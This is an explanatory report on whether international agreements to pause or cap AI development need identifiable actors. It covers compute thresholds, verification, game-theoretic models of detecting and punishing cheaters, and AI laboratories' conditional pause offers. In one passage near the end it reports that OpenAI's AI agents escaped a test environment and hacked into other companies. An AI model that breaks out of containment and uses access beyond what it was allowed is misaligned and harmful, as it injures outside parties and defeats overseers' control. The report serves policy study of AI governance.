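# International Agreements to Pause or Limit AI, and Whether They Need Identifiable Actors

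## What a pause or capability limit asks for, and what "identifiable" can mean

A pause on artificial intelligence is an agreed halt to the development of AI systems beyond a stated point, for a fixed or open-ended period. A capability limit is an agreed ceiling on what AI systems may be able to do. Both remain proposals at the international level, and a common objection is that neither could ever become an actual agreement. On this view, an agreement needs a small set of identifiable parties who can make promises and submit to checks, so development by dispersed or anonymous people would defeat it.

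The assumption goes back at least to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that would "include all key actors". Soon afterwards, Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* made an early form of the objection, that a moratorium in the United States would probably rely on companies and universities certifying their own compliance. It added that nobody had an easy way to list everyone who would have to certify. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir, a researcher in international relations, observes that by 2026 technology executives, security officials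 and religious leaders were all asking whether AI could be paused. He takes most seriously a conditional slowdown, verified among the "handful of actors" able to build the most capable systems.

### Few parties, and parties one can identify

The objection contains two conditions, and either can hold without the other.

One requirement is that the parties be few, and at present they are. Frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose ones, cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the number of American firms producing them at five to ten. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, pointed out in *Import AI 409* (2025) that a lot of AI policy relies on only a very small number of entities being able to amass enough compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. That number can grow, because the cost of reproducing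 a capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models how each fall in cost gives more actors a private reason to acquire the capability.

The other condition is that the parties be identifiable, which has little to do with how many there are. Banks have millions of customers, yet governments require them to establish who those customers are. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* cites that duty, along with airlines' duty to check passenger lists, as a precedent for checking who uses large amounts of compute. Conversely, if only three organisations could train a dangerous system and one did so at an undeclared site behind a shell company, the other two would not know whom to confront. Having many known developers makes negotiation slow and inspection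 expensive, but both are still possible.

Meeting both conditions would not guarantee success. The forum essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that a pause fails even between rival states that know each other well, because neither can verify that the other has stopped and the first to pull decisively ahead wins permanently. Amir's main worry is similar. He doubts that Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it. These arguments concern trust between a few known parties, so whether they are right does not depend on whether the objection about dispersed volunteer or anonymous developers is right.

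### Why most proposals limit compute

The most direct way to limit capability is to ban a specific one. *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, an essay in the online magazine *Persuasion*, proposes that states prohibit superintelligence, roughly AI that far exceeds human ability, and that each state make sure nobody develops it on its territory. It is hard to specify what an inspector would measure to enforce such a ban.

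*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and explains why capability tests make a poor tripwire. Changing the wording of a test question can shift a model's score substantially, and testers cannot foresee every dangerous ability a system might have. Britain's AI Security Institute, which runs such tests, has said they cannot certify a system as safe. The results are also hard to interpret, since a model that answers biology questions well cannot necessarily help a novice make a weapon. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and by then the developer may already have crossed the line. The campaign group PauseAI includes expected capability in its proposed treaty, alongside limits on model size and compute, but Scholefield and colleagues report that the group admits capabilities are hard to predict and that this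 part may be hard to enforce.

So most proposals use a stand-in, the amount of compute used in training. In a training run, chips process a very large body of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The finished weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy. The usual measure of a run's size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and a compute threshold is the total above which an agreement regulates or bans the run. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds for international agreements as low as 10^21 FLOP and, in PauseAI's case, as high as 10^25, a ten-thousandfold spread. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would restrict certain research as well as the scale of training.

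Compute works as a stand-in for capability because of scaling laws. For a given model design, the basic measure of error falls as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. This pattern is an observation that no deeper theory guarantees, and it predicts average error much better than it predicts any particular skill. Better algorithms also let a developer reach the same ability with less compute, which is why many of the proposals provide for revising the threshold. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, in a reply to a critic, raises the question of whether any plan built on compute ceilings is simply a bet that the link between compute and capability will hold. Such plans do make that bet, and most of the people who draft thresholds know it.

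*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), published in early 2024, describes a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon's cloud business had announced. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage or networking. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the cluster performs 8 × 10^18 a second and passes 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks. Because other chips are faster or slower, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the compute used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade, so a cluster of this size is no longer remarkable.

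Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why regulating compute is feasible. Large amounts of it are *detectable*, because they fill buildings the size of several football fields and need power connections and permits. Compute is *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and while one person is using its capacity nobody else can. It is *quantifiable*, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply is also *concentrated*. When the study appeared, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

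None of the other ingredients of AI does as well. These are the ratings that Sastry and colleagues give to each input and to the trained model that results:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
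| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

In the last column, concentration rates high because few organisations produce the leading models, but once a model exists, its copies are very hard to find. One half of the objection therefore applies in this column, while the other does not.

The study acknowledges that detectability has limits. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility. A satellite image that shows the building does not show what the chips are computing. To learn that, inspectors would need the owner's records or a device attached to the hardware.

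### Four senses of "identifiable"

"Identifiable" can refer to several properties of an actor that an agreement might need. This report proposes its own division into four. An actor is *known* if others can name it and invite it to talks. It is *able to bind itself* if it can keep its promises, which requires control over the people and machines they cover. It is *locatable* if others can find its computing power. It is *traceable* if others can attribute a violation to it once they have noticed one.

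A large laboratory such as OpenAI is identifiable in the simplest sense, that of being known. It is also largely locatable and traceable, because its main computing sits in data centres that are hard to hide and its employees could report a violation. Whether it is identifiable in the second sense is doubtful, because a company answers to investors and to a government, and either may want it to continue its work.

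A state is better placed than a company to bind itself, because it can pass laws that bind the companies on its territory. It is also much better at hiding things. A government that has signed a treaty and attends every meeting may still run an undeclared site, so other parties can know who it is without being able to locate all of its activity. Tracing is harder across borders. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction, so the country where inspectors find the offending chips may not be the user's home country.

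Volunteer networks fit the four senses less well. In April 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect was training INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, on machines from 18 contributors across America, Australia and northern Europe. Clark thought that loose federations like this, which pool computing across the world, might be a new kind of player. The company coordinating the network is known, and diplomats could write to it, but it can promise only to stop coordinating, not that its contributors won't take their machines to another network. If the network accepts pseudonymous contributors, the company may not know who they are. Each contributor may also have far too few machines to be noticed. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) recommends that policymakers distinguish these decentralised networks from distributed training, in which one organisation usually spreads a run across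 several sites. A company that spreads its own training this way is still as well known as before, though the task of finding its computers changes.

The hardest case is an unknown person who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and alters it at home. Sastry and colleagues note that a single copy runs on relatively little compute, which makes it extremely difficult to tell which machines are running it, and that cheap further training can make a model less safe. This person isn't identifiable in any of the four senses, though the original model's developer may be identifiable in all of them. It is also unclear whether the person would be breaking an agreement, because the alteration may use a tiny fraction of the compute that any threshold covers.

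Strength in one sense can make up for weakness in another. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposal under which the United States and China would each know where all the chips are. It calls the deal "trustless", meaning that neither side could defect even if it wanted to. If that worked, it would matter much less how far either government could be trusted.

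### The claim and its denial

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan defend this claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, where restraint has required a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and has been enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI, they argue, has no such physical bottleneck. The core techniques are common knowledge, rival states can match the most advanced models within months, and open-weight models are only months behind. An effective regime would have to restrict published weights, access to commercial models and perhaps the movement of researchers. Even then, one discovery that made training cheap could make the regime unenforceable.

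Their argument is about non-proliferation, keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands, and only part of it applies to a pause. Followers who stay a few months behind a moving frontier do so partly by following what the leaders have just done. If the leaders stopped, the followers could still catch up, but to go further they would have to work out how, and pay for it, themselves. Cheap training, however, threatens a pause as much as it threatens non-proliferation.

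The firmest denial comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research organisation behind the draft by Scher and colleagues. In its *Summary* of that draft, MIRI grants that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so it proposes to control the hardware. A coalition led by the United States and China, with suppliers such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, would deny advanced chips and chipmaking machines to everyone outside it. Members would gather their own chips into monitored clusters so outsiders could not rent them remotely. Chips already outside the coalition would wear out or become obsolete. MIRI argues that with few chips left outside, the potential for unmonitored training "by anyone, anywhere" would shrink greatly, and the coalition could respond to any that remained with sanctions, then cyber operations, then seizure of the hardware.

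On this account, the plan can work even if a developer is anonymous and cannot promise anything, as long as the developer cannot get the chips. It still depends on identifiable actors, namely the few states and firms that control the supply of hardware. MIRI concedes a serious weakness, which is that research outside the coalition could reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs and, at the extreme, cancel the coalition's advantage. MIRI thinks a state with little compute would take many years to get that far.

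The smallest amount of hardware that can produce a system worth banning therefore matters to both sides. In *Is a pause enforceable*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that this amount could fall to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, half the Amazon cluster, before enforcement breaks down, provided that nobody is actively hiding the chips. They add that concealment may raise the figure.

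## Why small groups that can recognise a cheat cooperate more easily

States have no government above them to enforce their promises, so agreements between them usually rest on reciprocity, meaning each keeps its word because the others will retaliate if it doesn't. The political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) that whether reciprocity is enough depends on how far the parties' interests coincide, how much they care about the future, and how many of them there are. The number of parties matters because they have to identify whoever cheated, retaliate against that party alone, and have enough at stake to go through with it. When these conditions fail, the parties face what Axelrod and Keohane called a sanctioning problem, which tends to get worse as a group grows.

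A cheat is easy to identify when an agreement has only two parties. Suppose two states have halted large training runs and nobody else can carry one out. If one of them finds evidence of a run it did not order, it knows the other did. With a third capable state, each innocent state would have two suspects.

The usual model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in *The role of decentralized punishment*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, a player who cooperates gives up c to provide the other player with a larger benefit, b. Two cooperators get b − c each and two defectors get nothing, but each player always saves c by defecting. If the two meet repeatedly, they can play "tit for tat", cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. Defecting once then saves a player c in this round but loses them b in the next, so a player who values next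 round's b more than this round's c does better to cooperate.

Cooperation that relies on the threat of retaliation breaks down when both players know which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both defect in it. Since both will defect then, neither gains by cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, however long the game is. A pause with a fixed expiry date, such as the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter asked for, has a last round. Real parties keep trading and negotiating after an agreement lapses, so they still have something to lose by defecting on the final day, but that incentive comes from outside the agreement.

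### How likely tracing has to be

A simple model shows how reliably violations of a pause would need to be traced to deter cheating. In the model, a party that cheats gains d each period until the others trace the violation to it, which they do with probability q in each period. After that, it loses L per period permanently. A party that complies gets zero in every period. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a party gives to a gain one period later. At δ = 0.9, a gain next period counts for 90% of the same gain now.

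A loss of L in every period for ever is worth L/(1 − δ) when it begins. The value V of cheating is therefore this period's gain plus the discounted value of what follows, which is either more cheating or the penalty:

V = d + δ[(1 − q)V − qL/(1 − δ)]

Solving for V shows that it is zero or negative, so that cheating does not pay, when

q ≥ d(1 − δ)/(δL)

With δ = 0.9 and a penalty as large as the gain, q has to be at least 11%. That is a fairly modest requirement. The others can miss the cheat eight years out of nine on average and still deter it, because the penalty lasts so long once it starts. Shorter penalties and less patient parties change the picture quickly:

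| Discount factor δ | Penalty per period | How long it lasts | Lowest q that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Three times the gain | For good | 4% |
| 0.9 | Equal to the gain | For good | 11% |
| 0.9 | Equal to the gain | Five periods | 27% |
| 0.7 | Equal to the gain | For good | 43% |
| 0.5 | Equal to the gain | For good | 100% |

Harsher sanctions can make up for a small chance of tracing the cheat, but if that chance, q, is zero, no penalty deters cheating because the cheat never faces it.

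Cooperation depends on the chance of tracing a violation to the party responsible, which is smaller than the chance of noticing the violation. If the parties have a 50% chance each year of noticing that someone has broken the pause, and a 20% chance of then working out who did it, q is 10%, just short of the 11% in the table. Doubling the spending on satellites would help little if the satellites only confirmed that a violation had happened somewhere. The calculation also leaves out the chance of blaming an innocent party, which makes compliance less attractive.

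### What more parties change

The number of parties doesn't appear in that formula, but the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) makes the classic argument that it matters. Olson sorted groups by how likely they are to provide collective goods, which benefit every member whether or not that member contributed. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough to provide the good alone. In an "intermediate" group, no member would do that, but there are few enough members to notice who is contributing, and the good may or may not be provided. In a "latent" group, no one notices a missing contribution, so no one contributes unless something else compels or rewards them.

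The United States and China would probably form what Olson calls an intermediate group. Neither can bring about a pause alone, since halting its own work does not stop the other. Under Olson's theory, the two states therefore have a chance of success that a large group would lack, but no assurance of it.

Olson's test was whether members can notice what others do. He thought the number of members was the most obvious influence on this, but not the only one. A group can also make shirking visible by publishing each member's contribution, for example. He doubted that such arrangements could achieve much, and wrote that he knew of no group that had done much to make individual actions noticeable "apart from improve information". That exception matters a great deal for an AI pause, because the purpose of verification is to improve information.

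His argument also needs adjusting for AI. Members of a latent group shirk because one contribution more or less makes no difference to the total. But when a single breach can spoil an agreement, its success depends on every party complying, and each added party lowers the chance that all of them will. If each party independently has a 99% chance of complying in a given year, the chance that all comply is 98% for 2 parties, 82% for 20 and 13% for 200. For the group of 200 to reach 98%, each member would have to be 99.99% reliable.

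The risk of a breach also accumulates over time. Two parties have an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a breach, the same as 20 parties over one year, so an open-ended pause would strain even a very small group. These figures rest on the strong assumption that each party's decision to breach is independent of the others'. If a shared event, such as a war or a change in technology, made all 200 parties break the agreement together or not at all, the chance of a year without a breach would stay at 99%. Real parties fall somewhere between these two cases, and they also watch one another. A member of the group of 200 that does this arithmetic will conclude that another member is probably cheating already, and will have less reason to hold back.

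Olson also distinguished goods by whether outsiders can take them away from the members. A lobby that wins a tax cut loses nothing if a firm that never paid its dues also benefits. But when a cartel raises prices by cutting output, a single firm outside it can keep expanding until it has taken all the sales. Cartels therefore tend to need every firm to take part, which gives any firm that refuses extraordinary bargaining power.

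A pause shares features of both. Non-members can benefit from lower AI risk without using up that benefit. But the commercial and military lead that members forgo is more like the cartel's high price, and one developer outside the agreement could take it. Each potential holdout could therefore ask for something in return for joining. A party to a two-party agreement faces only one other party that could drive a hard bargain, compared with nineteen in a twenty-party agreement.

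### Punishing everyone when nobody knows who cheated

Parties that notice a violation but cannot identify the violator can still punish the whole group. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows how this could sustain a cartel. Each firm agrees to limit its output to keep the price high. No firm can see how much the others produce, but they all see the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces or when demand is weak.

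The firms settle on a trigger price in advance. If the market price drops below it, they all abandon their production limits for a fixed time, then return to them. During this price war, each firm produces the amount that earns it the most, given what the others produce. A firm that secretly overproduces earns more at first but makes a price war more likely, and the firms set their terms so that the expected loss cancels the gain.

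In this arrangement no firm ever cheats, but price wars still break out because demand sometimes falls. Every firm knows that weak demand is to blame. They go through with the price war anyway because, if the cartel excused low prices, each member would have a reason to overproduce. Collective punishment of this kind deters cheating without anyone having to identify a cheat, but it regularly punishes innocent parties for bad luck.

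In an AI agreement, the trigger might be the appearance of a model better than any the agreement allows. Everyone would then resume development for, say, a year, and the wish to avoid that year would give each party a reason to comply. But firms in a price war lose only profits, and they can restore the old price afterwards. A year of unrestricted training would produce the systems that the pause was meant to prevent, and the parties could not unlearn what they had discovered. The threat also would not deter a party that would welcome the race, and such a party might even fake the trigger.

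Green and Porter also assumed a stable industry in which firms know one another's costs and can work out what each will do. AI developers know much less about their rivals, and the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps changing. An unexpectedly capable model could come from cheating, from a legal improvement in algorithms, or from a developer who never joined the agreement.

The alternative is evidence that points more towards one party than another. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) uses such evidence to prove a folk theorem, a result showing that patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including cooperative ones. The paper's central condition, called pairwise identifiability, is that for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation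 by the other.

Two laboratories that have agreed to leave their chips idle might share one electricity meter. Suspiciously high readings might occur 5% of the time when both comply and 40% of the time when either cheats. A high reading would then be good evidence that one of them cheated, but it wouldn't show which one. *Folk theorems by FLM (1994)*, a blog summary by yyasuda (2005), distinguishes two conditions. The individual condition requires only that observers can tell one player's different actions apart, while the pairwise condition requires that they can tell one player's cheating from another's. The shared meter meets only the individual condition. Separate meters would meet the pairwise condition too, because cheating by either laboratory would make a high reading more likely only on that laboratory's meter.

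Whether a group can identify a cheat affects whom punishment harms. When evidence points to one laboratory, the others can cut its share of the benefits and divide that share among those who look innocent. The group loses nothing overall, so its members have little reason to hesitate to punish. When the evidence doesn't show which laboratory cheated, they can deter cheating only by destroying something they all value, as a cartel does in a price war.

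Levine and colleagues showed that if the condition is met and the players discount the future little enough, they can sustain any feasible division of payoffs that gives each at least what it could secure for itself. *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin* (2010), a later post by the same blogger, reports a version that is easier to apply here, covering any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the game played once. That includes a pause if an unrestricted race is such an equilibrium and all parties prefer the pause.

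The theorem requires evidence to shift the odds differently for different suspects, but not to prove guilt, since patient players can let many weak indications add up. Governments may find this harder than the players in a model do. They would have to impose costly sanctions on a rival because a meter had read high more often than chance would predict.

### Cooperation among strangers

In some other results, players cooperate without knowing who anybody is, which seems to undermine the whole argument. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* describes how enforcement varies with group size. Small groups can observe an individual's behaviour and exclude or punish that person. Large groups, which have less information about the past, can rely on contagion, in which one defection sets off others.

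Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, gave an example of a community that sustains cooperation even though each member knows only what has happened to him or her. Members meet in changing pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who meets a defector starts to defect against everybody, which makes their later partners do the same, and cooperation eventually collapses throughout the community. This deters cheating because the collapse would also reach the cheat, even though nobody else could tell who started it.

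The threat that defection will spread has a weakness, because someone who has just been cheated may prefer to absorb the loss and go on cooperating rather than hasten the collapse by retaliating. If everyone did so, defection would not spread and nobody would be deterred from cheating. *Lecture 16* (2023), a set of slides hosted by Northwestern University, presents Glenn Ellison's 1994 solution. The players watch a public random draw, and the probability they attach to it determines how far the punishment spreads. A higher probability gives players who have met no defector more reason to cooperate, while a lower one gives players who have met a defector more reason to retaliate, since holding back would do less to protect future cooperation. Ellison proved that, for any population size and any stakes of the dilemma, some probability gives both kinds of player enough reason to do so if they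 are patient enough, and everyone then always cooperates.

These models are counterexamples to the claim that cooperation always needs identifiable actors. Whether they help with AI depends on three of their features.

Patience is the easiest to check. In a community of 200 people who meet in pairs, each defector can turn at most one new person per round, so the number of defectors can at most double each round and a collapse needs at least eight rounds to reach everyone. The original cheat profits in the meantime, so the threat of collapse deters cheating only if players care a good deal about what happens afterwards. An AI company that depends on its next round of funding, or a government facing an election, may not. Expecting the contest to be short has the same effect as impatience. If a party with δ = 0.9 also sees a 30% chance each year that some event will end the contest and make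 later penalties meaningless, its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. In the tracing formula above, with a penalty equal to the gain, the chance of tracing needed to deter the party then rises from 11% to 59%.

The argument from repeated play is more doubtful. The models require many encounters in which a victim notices each defection immediately and can respond. Developers don't meet in pairs, and a secret training run has no immediate victim, so it wouldn't set off retaliation that could spread through the group. The models fit better when laboratories share safety research or give one another access to their systems, because a partner would soon notice if the other stopped reciprocating. Laboratories could punish a partner that broke such an arrangement by withdrawing from it, but this would do little against a hidden run.

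The last feature is that players can survive a defection. A cheated player in Kandori's community loses one round's payoff and plays on. Under a pause, contagion would mean that more and more developers resumed work. This raises the same objection as the cartel's price war, and the contagion would also have no agreed end date.

Contagion is fragile even in the anonymous, randomly matched prisoner's dilemma. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) adds players who always take the same action whatever the incentives. It shows that cooperation becomes impossible if the likely number of such players varies smoothly, so that one more or fewer is hardly surprising. The intuition is that a community must expect some defections from these players. If it reacts to every defection, cooperation collapses even though no rational player has cheated, but if it tolerates a few, a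 rational player can cheat unnoticed. An anonymous system would therefore need to have almost no such players, but AI has plausible candidates, such as a developer convinced that advanced AI will save lives or a government that has decided to ignore the agreement.

A second result in Kandori's abstract may be more useful. If each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically, it can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome. The label need not reveal a legal name. A cloud provider could refuse computing power to any account without a valid licence, which would give a pseudonymous user who wanted to keep the account a reason to behave. But the threat of losing a label doesn't deter a user who can discard a bad one and get a new one free.

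### Large groups that inspect their members

A large group can cooperate much better once its members have names or lasting labels. David Hume wrote that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow, because each would see that his own failure meant "the abandoning of the whole project", but that a thousand people could never manage it. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) quote him in *Repeated Games with Many Players* and then point to the maple syrup producers of Quebec, whose federation organises more than 7,000 producers and covers over 90% of Canadian output. The federation monitors its members' sales and regularly has violators' sugar shacks searched and their syrup impounded. Violators may also face fines, lawsuits and finally the loss of their farms. Sugaya and Wolitzky know of no evidence that the producers comply for fear of a price war.

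Their mathematics explains why the federation works this way. They consider N players whose patience is measured by δ, and a channel capacity C, which measures how much the available signals can reveal about what individual players did. If (1 − δ)N/C is large, the players behave almost as if there were no future, and cooperation is impossible. Cooperation among more players therefore requires more patience, more information or both.

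Random inspection can supply the information. Suppose inspectors choose M of the N players at random in each period and learn exactly what those players did. Cooperation is possible if (1 − δ)N log(N)/M is small. If a group grows from 20 to 200 players and their patience, δ, stays the same, inspectors can hold that quantity constant by raising the number of visits per period from 2 (10% of players) to about 35 (about 18%), which should be feasible.

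Collective punishment scales far worse. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that it cannot support cooperation if (1 − δ)exp(N^(1−ρ)) is large for some positive number ρ. If ρ is one half and the group again grows from 20 players to 200, 1 − δ would have to shrink by a factor of about 16,000 to keep this expression from rising. For example, δ would have to rise from 0.9 to 0.999994. These theorems concern limits and do not give an exact value at which cooperation starts, so the numbers only illustrate how quickly the requirement becomes stricter. The results are still a strong reason to think that a large agreement on AI would have to single out violators.

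Inspection by lot requires a list to draw from. The federation knows where syrup producers' farms are, but an AI developer whose name or site is missing from the register cannot be selected, however many inspectors there are. The result therefore favours an agreement with many registered data centres, but offers little against undeclared data centres. An agreement between states also lacks an authority comparable to the government behind the federation.

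A large group may need the power to punish cheats as well as identify them. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) again considers groups in which some players never cooperate, but now each player can be identified. A large population still cannot get its members to provide a collective good voluntarily, even with cash rewards reserved for contributors. It can if it is able to penalise those who don't contribute. Roughly, any rational member can copy the shirkers, so cooperation requires every rational member to do at least as well as a shirker. They cannot all do so if shirkers do better than average. Penalties prevent this by lowering what a shirker gets. An AI agreement that offered members only subsidies or shared technology would not solve this problem.

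### When a breach leaves no later punishment

In all of these models, punishment comes after the offence. But an AI breakout, meaning a secret or open advance beyond the agreed limit, might leave nobody able to punish it. If the winner's lead is permanent, as *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* holds, the repeated game ends with the breakout and the winner never suffers the penalty L.

Such a cheat is deterred by the chance that others will trace it before it finishes. If the project takes two years and the chance of tracing is the 11% a year that sufficed earlier, the cheat has a 79% chance of finishing first. Leaving discounting aside, the penalty would have to be worth nearly four times the prize to deter it. If the chance of tracing were 50% a year, the cheat would finish first only a quarter of the time, and a penalty worth a third of the prize would be enough. A government that regards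 the prize as permanent security may think no penalty comes close to it in value. To deter that government, tracing would have to be nearly certain, or the others would have to be able to stop the project once they found it.

If a capability limit is set well below the level at which a system becomes dangerous, the first party to exceed it gains a modest lead. The response window, the time the others have to act before the advance becomes decisive, is then long enough for ordinary reciprocity to work. This favours a low limit. But a lower limit also covers smaller training runs, which more organisations can afford, so more parties must comply for the agreement to work.

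## Who can make a promise that binds: laboratories, governments and those they answer for

An identifiable developer may still be unable to make a lasting promise, because its chief executive answers to a board, investors and the courts. Governments may have the same problem, since a president answers to a legislature and to voters at the next election. Models of repeated play omit these divisions by treating each party as a single player that decides whether to comply and then does so.

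### What the laboratories have offered

The most detailed plan for a pause among companies is Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023), which proposed that developers test their frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and notify the other developers, who would stop work on similar models. The first developer would then contain the model, study why it failed and add safeguards. Work would resume only after the model had met a safety threshold, possibly stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

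Developers would also have to withhold related research and restrict access to similar models already in use. They cannot restrict access to a model whose weights they have published, so Alaga and Schuett wanted participants to keep the weights of frontier models private. They left open two difficult questions: how dangerous a model must be to fail, and how alike two models must be to count as similar.

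The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who holds a developer to its word:

| Version | What binds a developer | Who checks | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers, with penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
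| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with a shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | The law | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett point out that the contract might not stop a developer, because in many countries it is difficult or impossible to force a company to perform a contract. The developer could pay the penalty and carry on. They thought the mutual auditor offered the best balance between what would be good for society and what companies might accept, but in 2023 they knew of only one organisation that seemed able to do the job, ARC Evals (now METR).

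By 2026, an agreement to pause or limit AI would have needed the consent of only a few people, all of them famous. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have all warned that AI could endanger humanity. One optimistic argument is that together they have the money, skill and contacts to arrange a mutual pause, so it is hard to see what stops them. They would also need Xi Jinping, China's leader, but it isn't obvious that he would refuse to talk.

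The parties are easy to identify here, but the executives may not have enough control to bind their companies, because much of their power depends on investors and staff who expect progress. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its formal authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. An executive who tried to halt the company's main work could meet similar resistance.

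The executives may not want a pause either. Suppose two of them each think a race has a 49% chance of leaving their own company dominant over the world, a 49% chance of leaving the rival dominant, and a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe for everybody. Someone who cares mostly about winning might prefer that gamble to sharing power permanently. An executive who believes that a rival's AI would be far more dangerous than his own also has a reason to stay ahead, even if he could verify everything the rival did.

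In public, the companies have offered to pause only on conditions. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses an essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic wanted several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to check the others. The participants would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. None of these arrangements exists yet, so Anthropic's offer does not currently oblige it to do anything. No laboratory paused after the 2023 open letter, and Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

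In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to Sam Altman, the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI could evidently pause when it chose to, but it had no obligation to anyone to continue the pause and could end it at will.

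A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing development in case that became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) describes an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". None of the signatories committed to stop work. They included senior executives, but most employees have no authority to stop a company's training runs.

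OpenAI responded similarly. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The company hoped to contribute to US government-led work on the necessary tools.

In September Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing to place independent evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and seek cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged to do the same, and Musk posted that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

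Resident evaluators could see whether a large training run was under way, which would make a later pause easier to check. But a company can admit evaluators and keep training at full speed, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet promised to build anything more slowly.

### When the promise itself may be illegal

American competition law gives the companies a reason not to promise anything firmer. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn some agreements *per se*, without considering any justification, and the standard example is a deal among competitors to restrict output. A coordinated pause could fit that description, since rival companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

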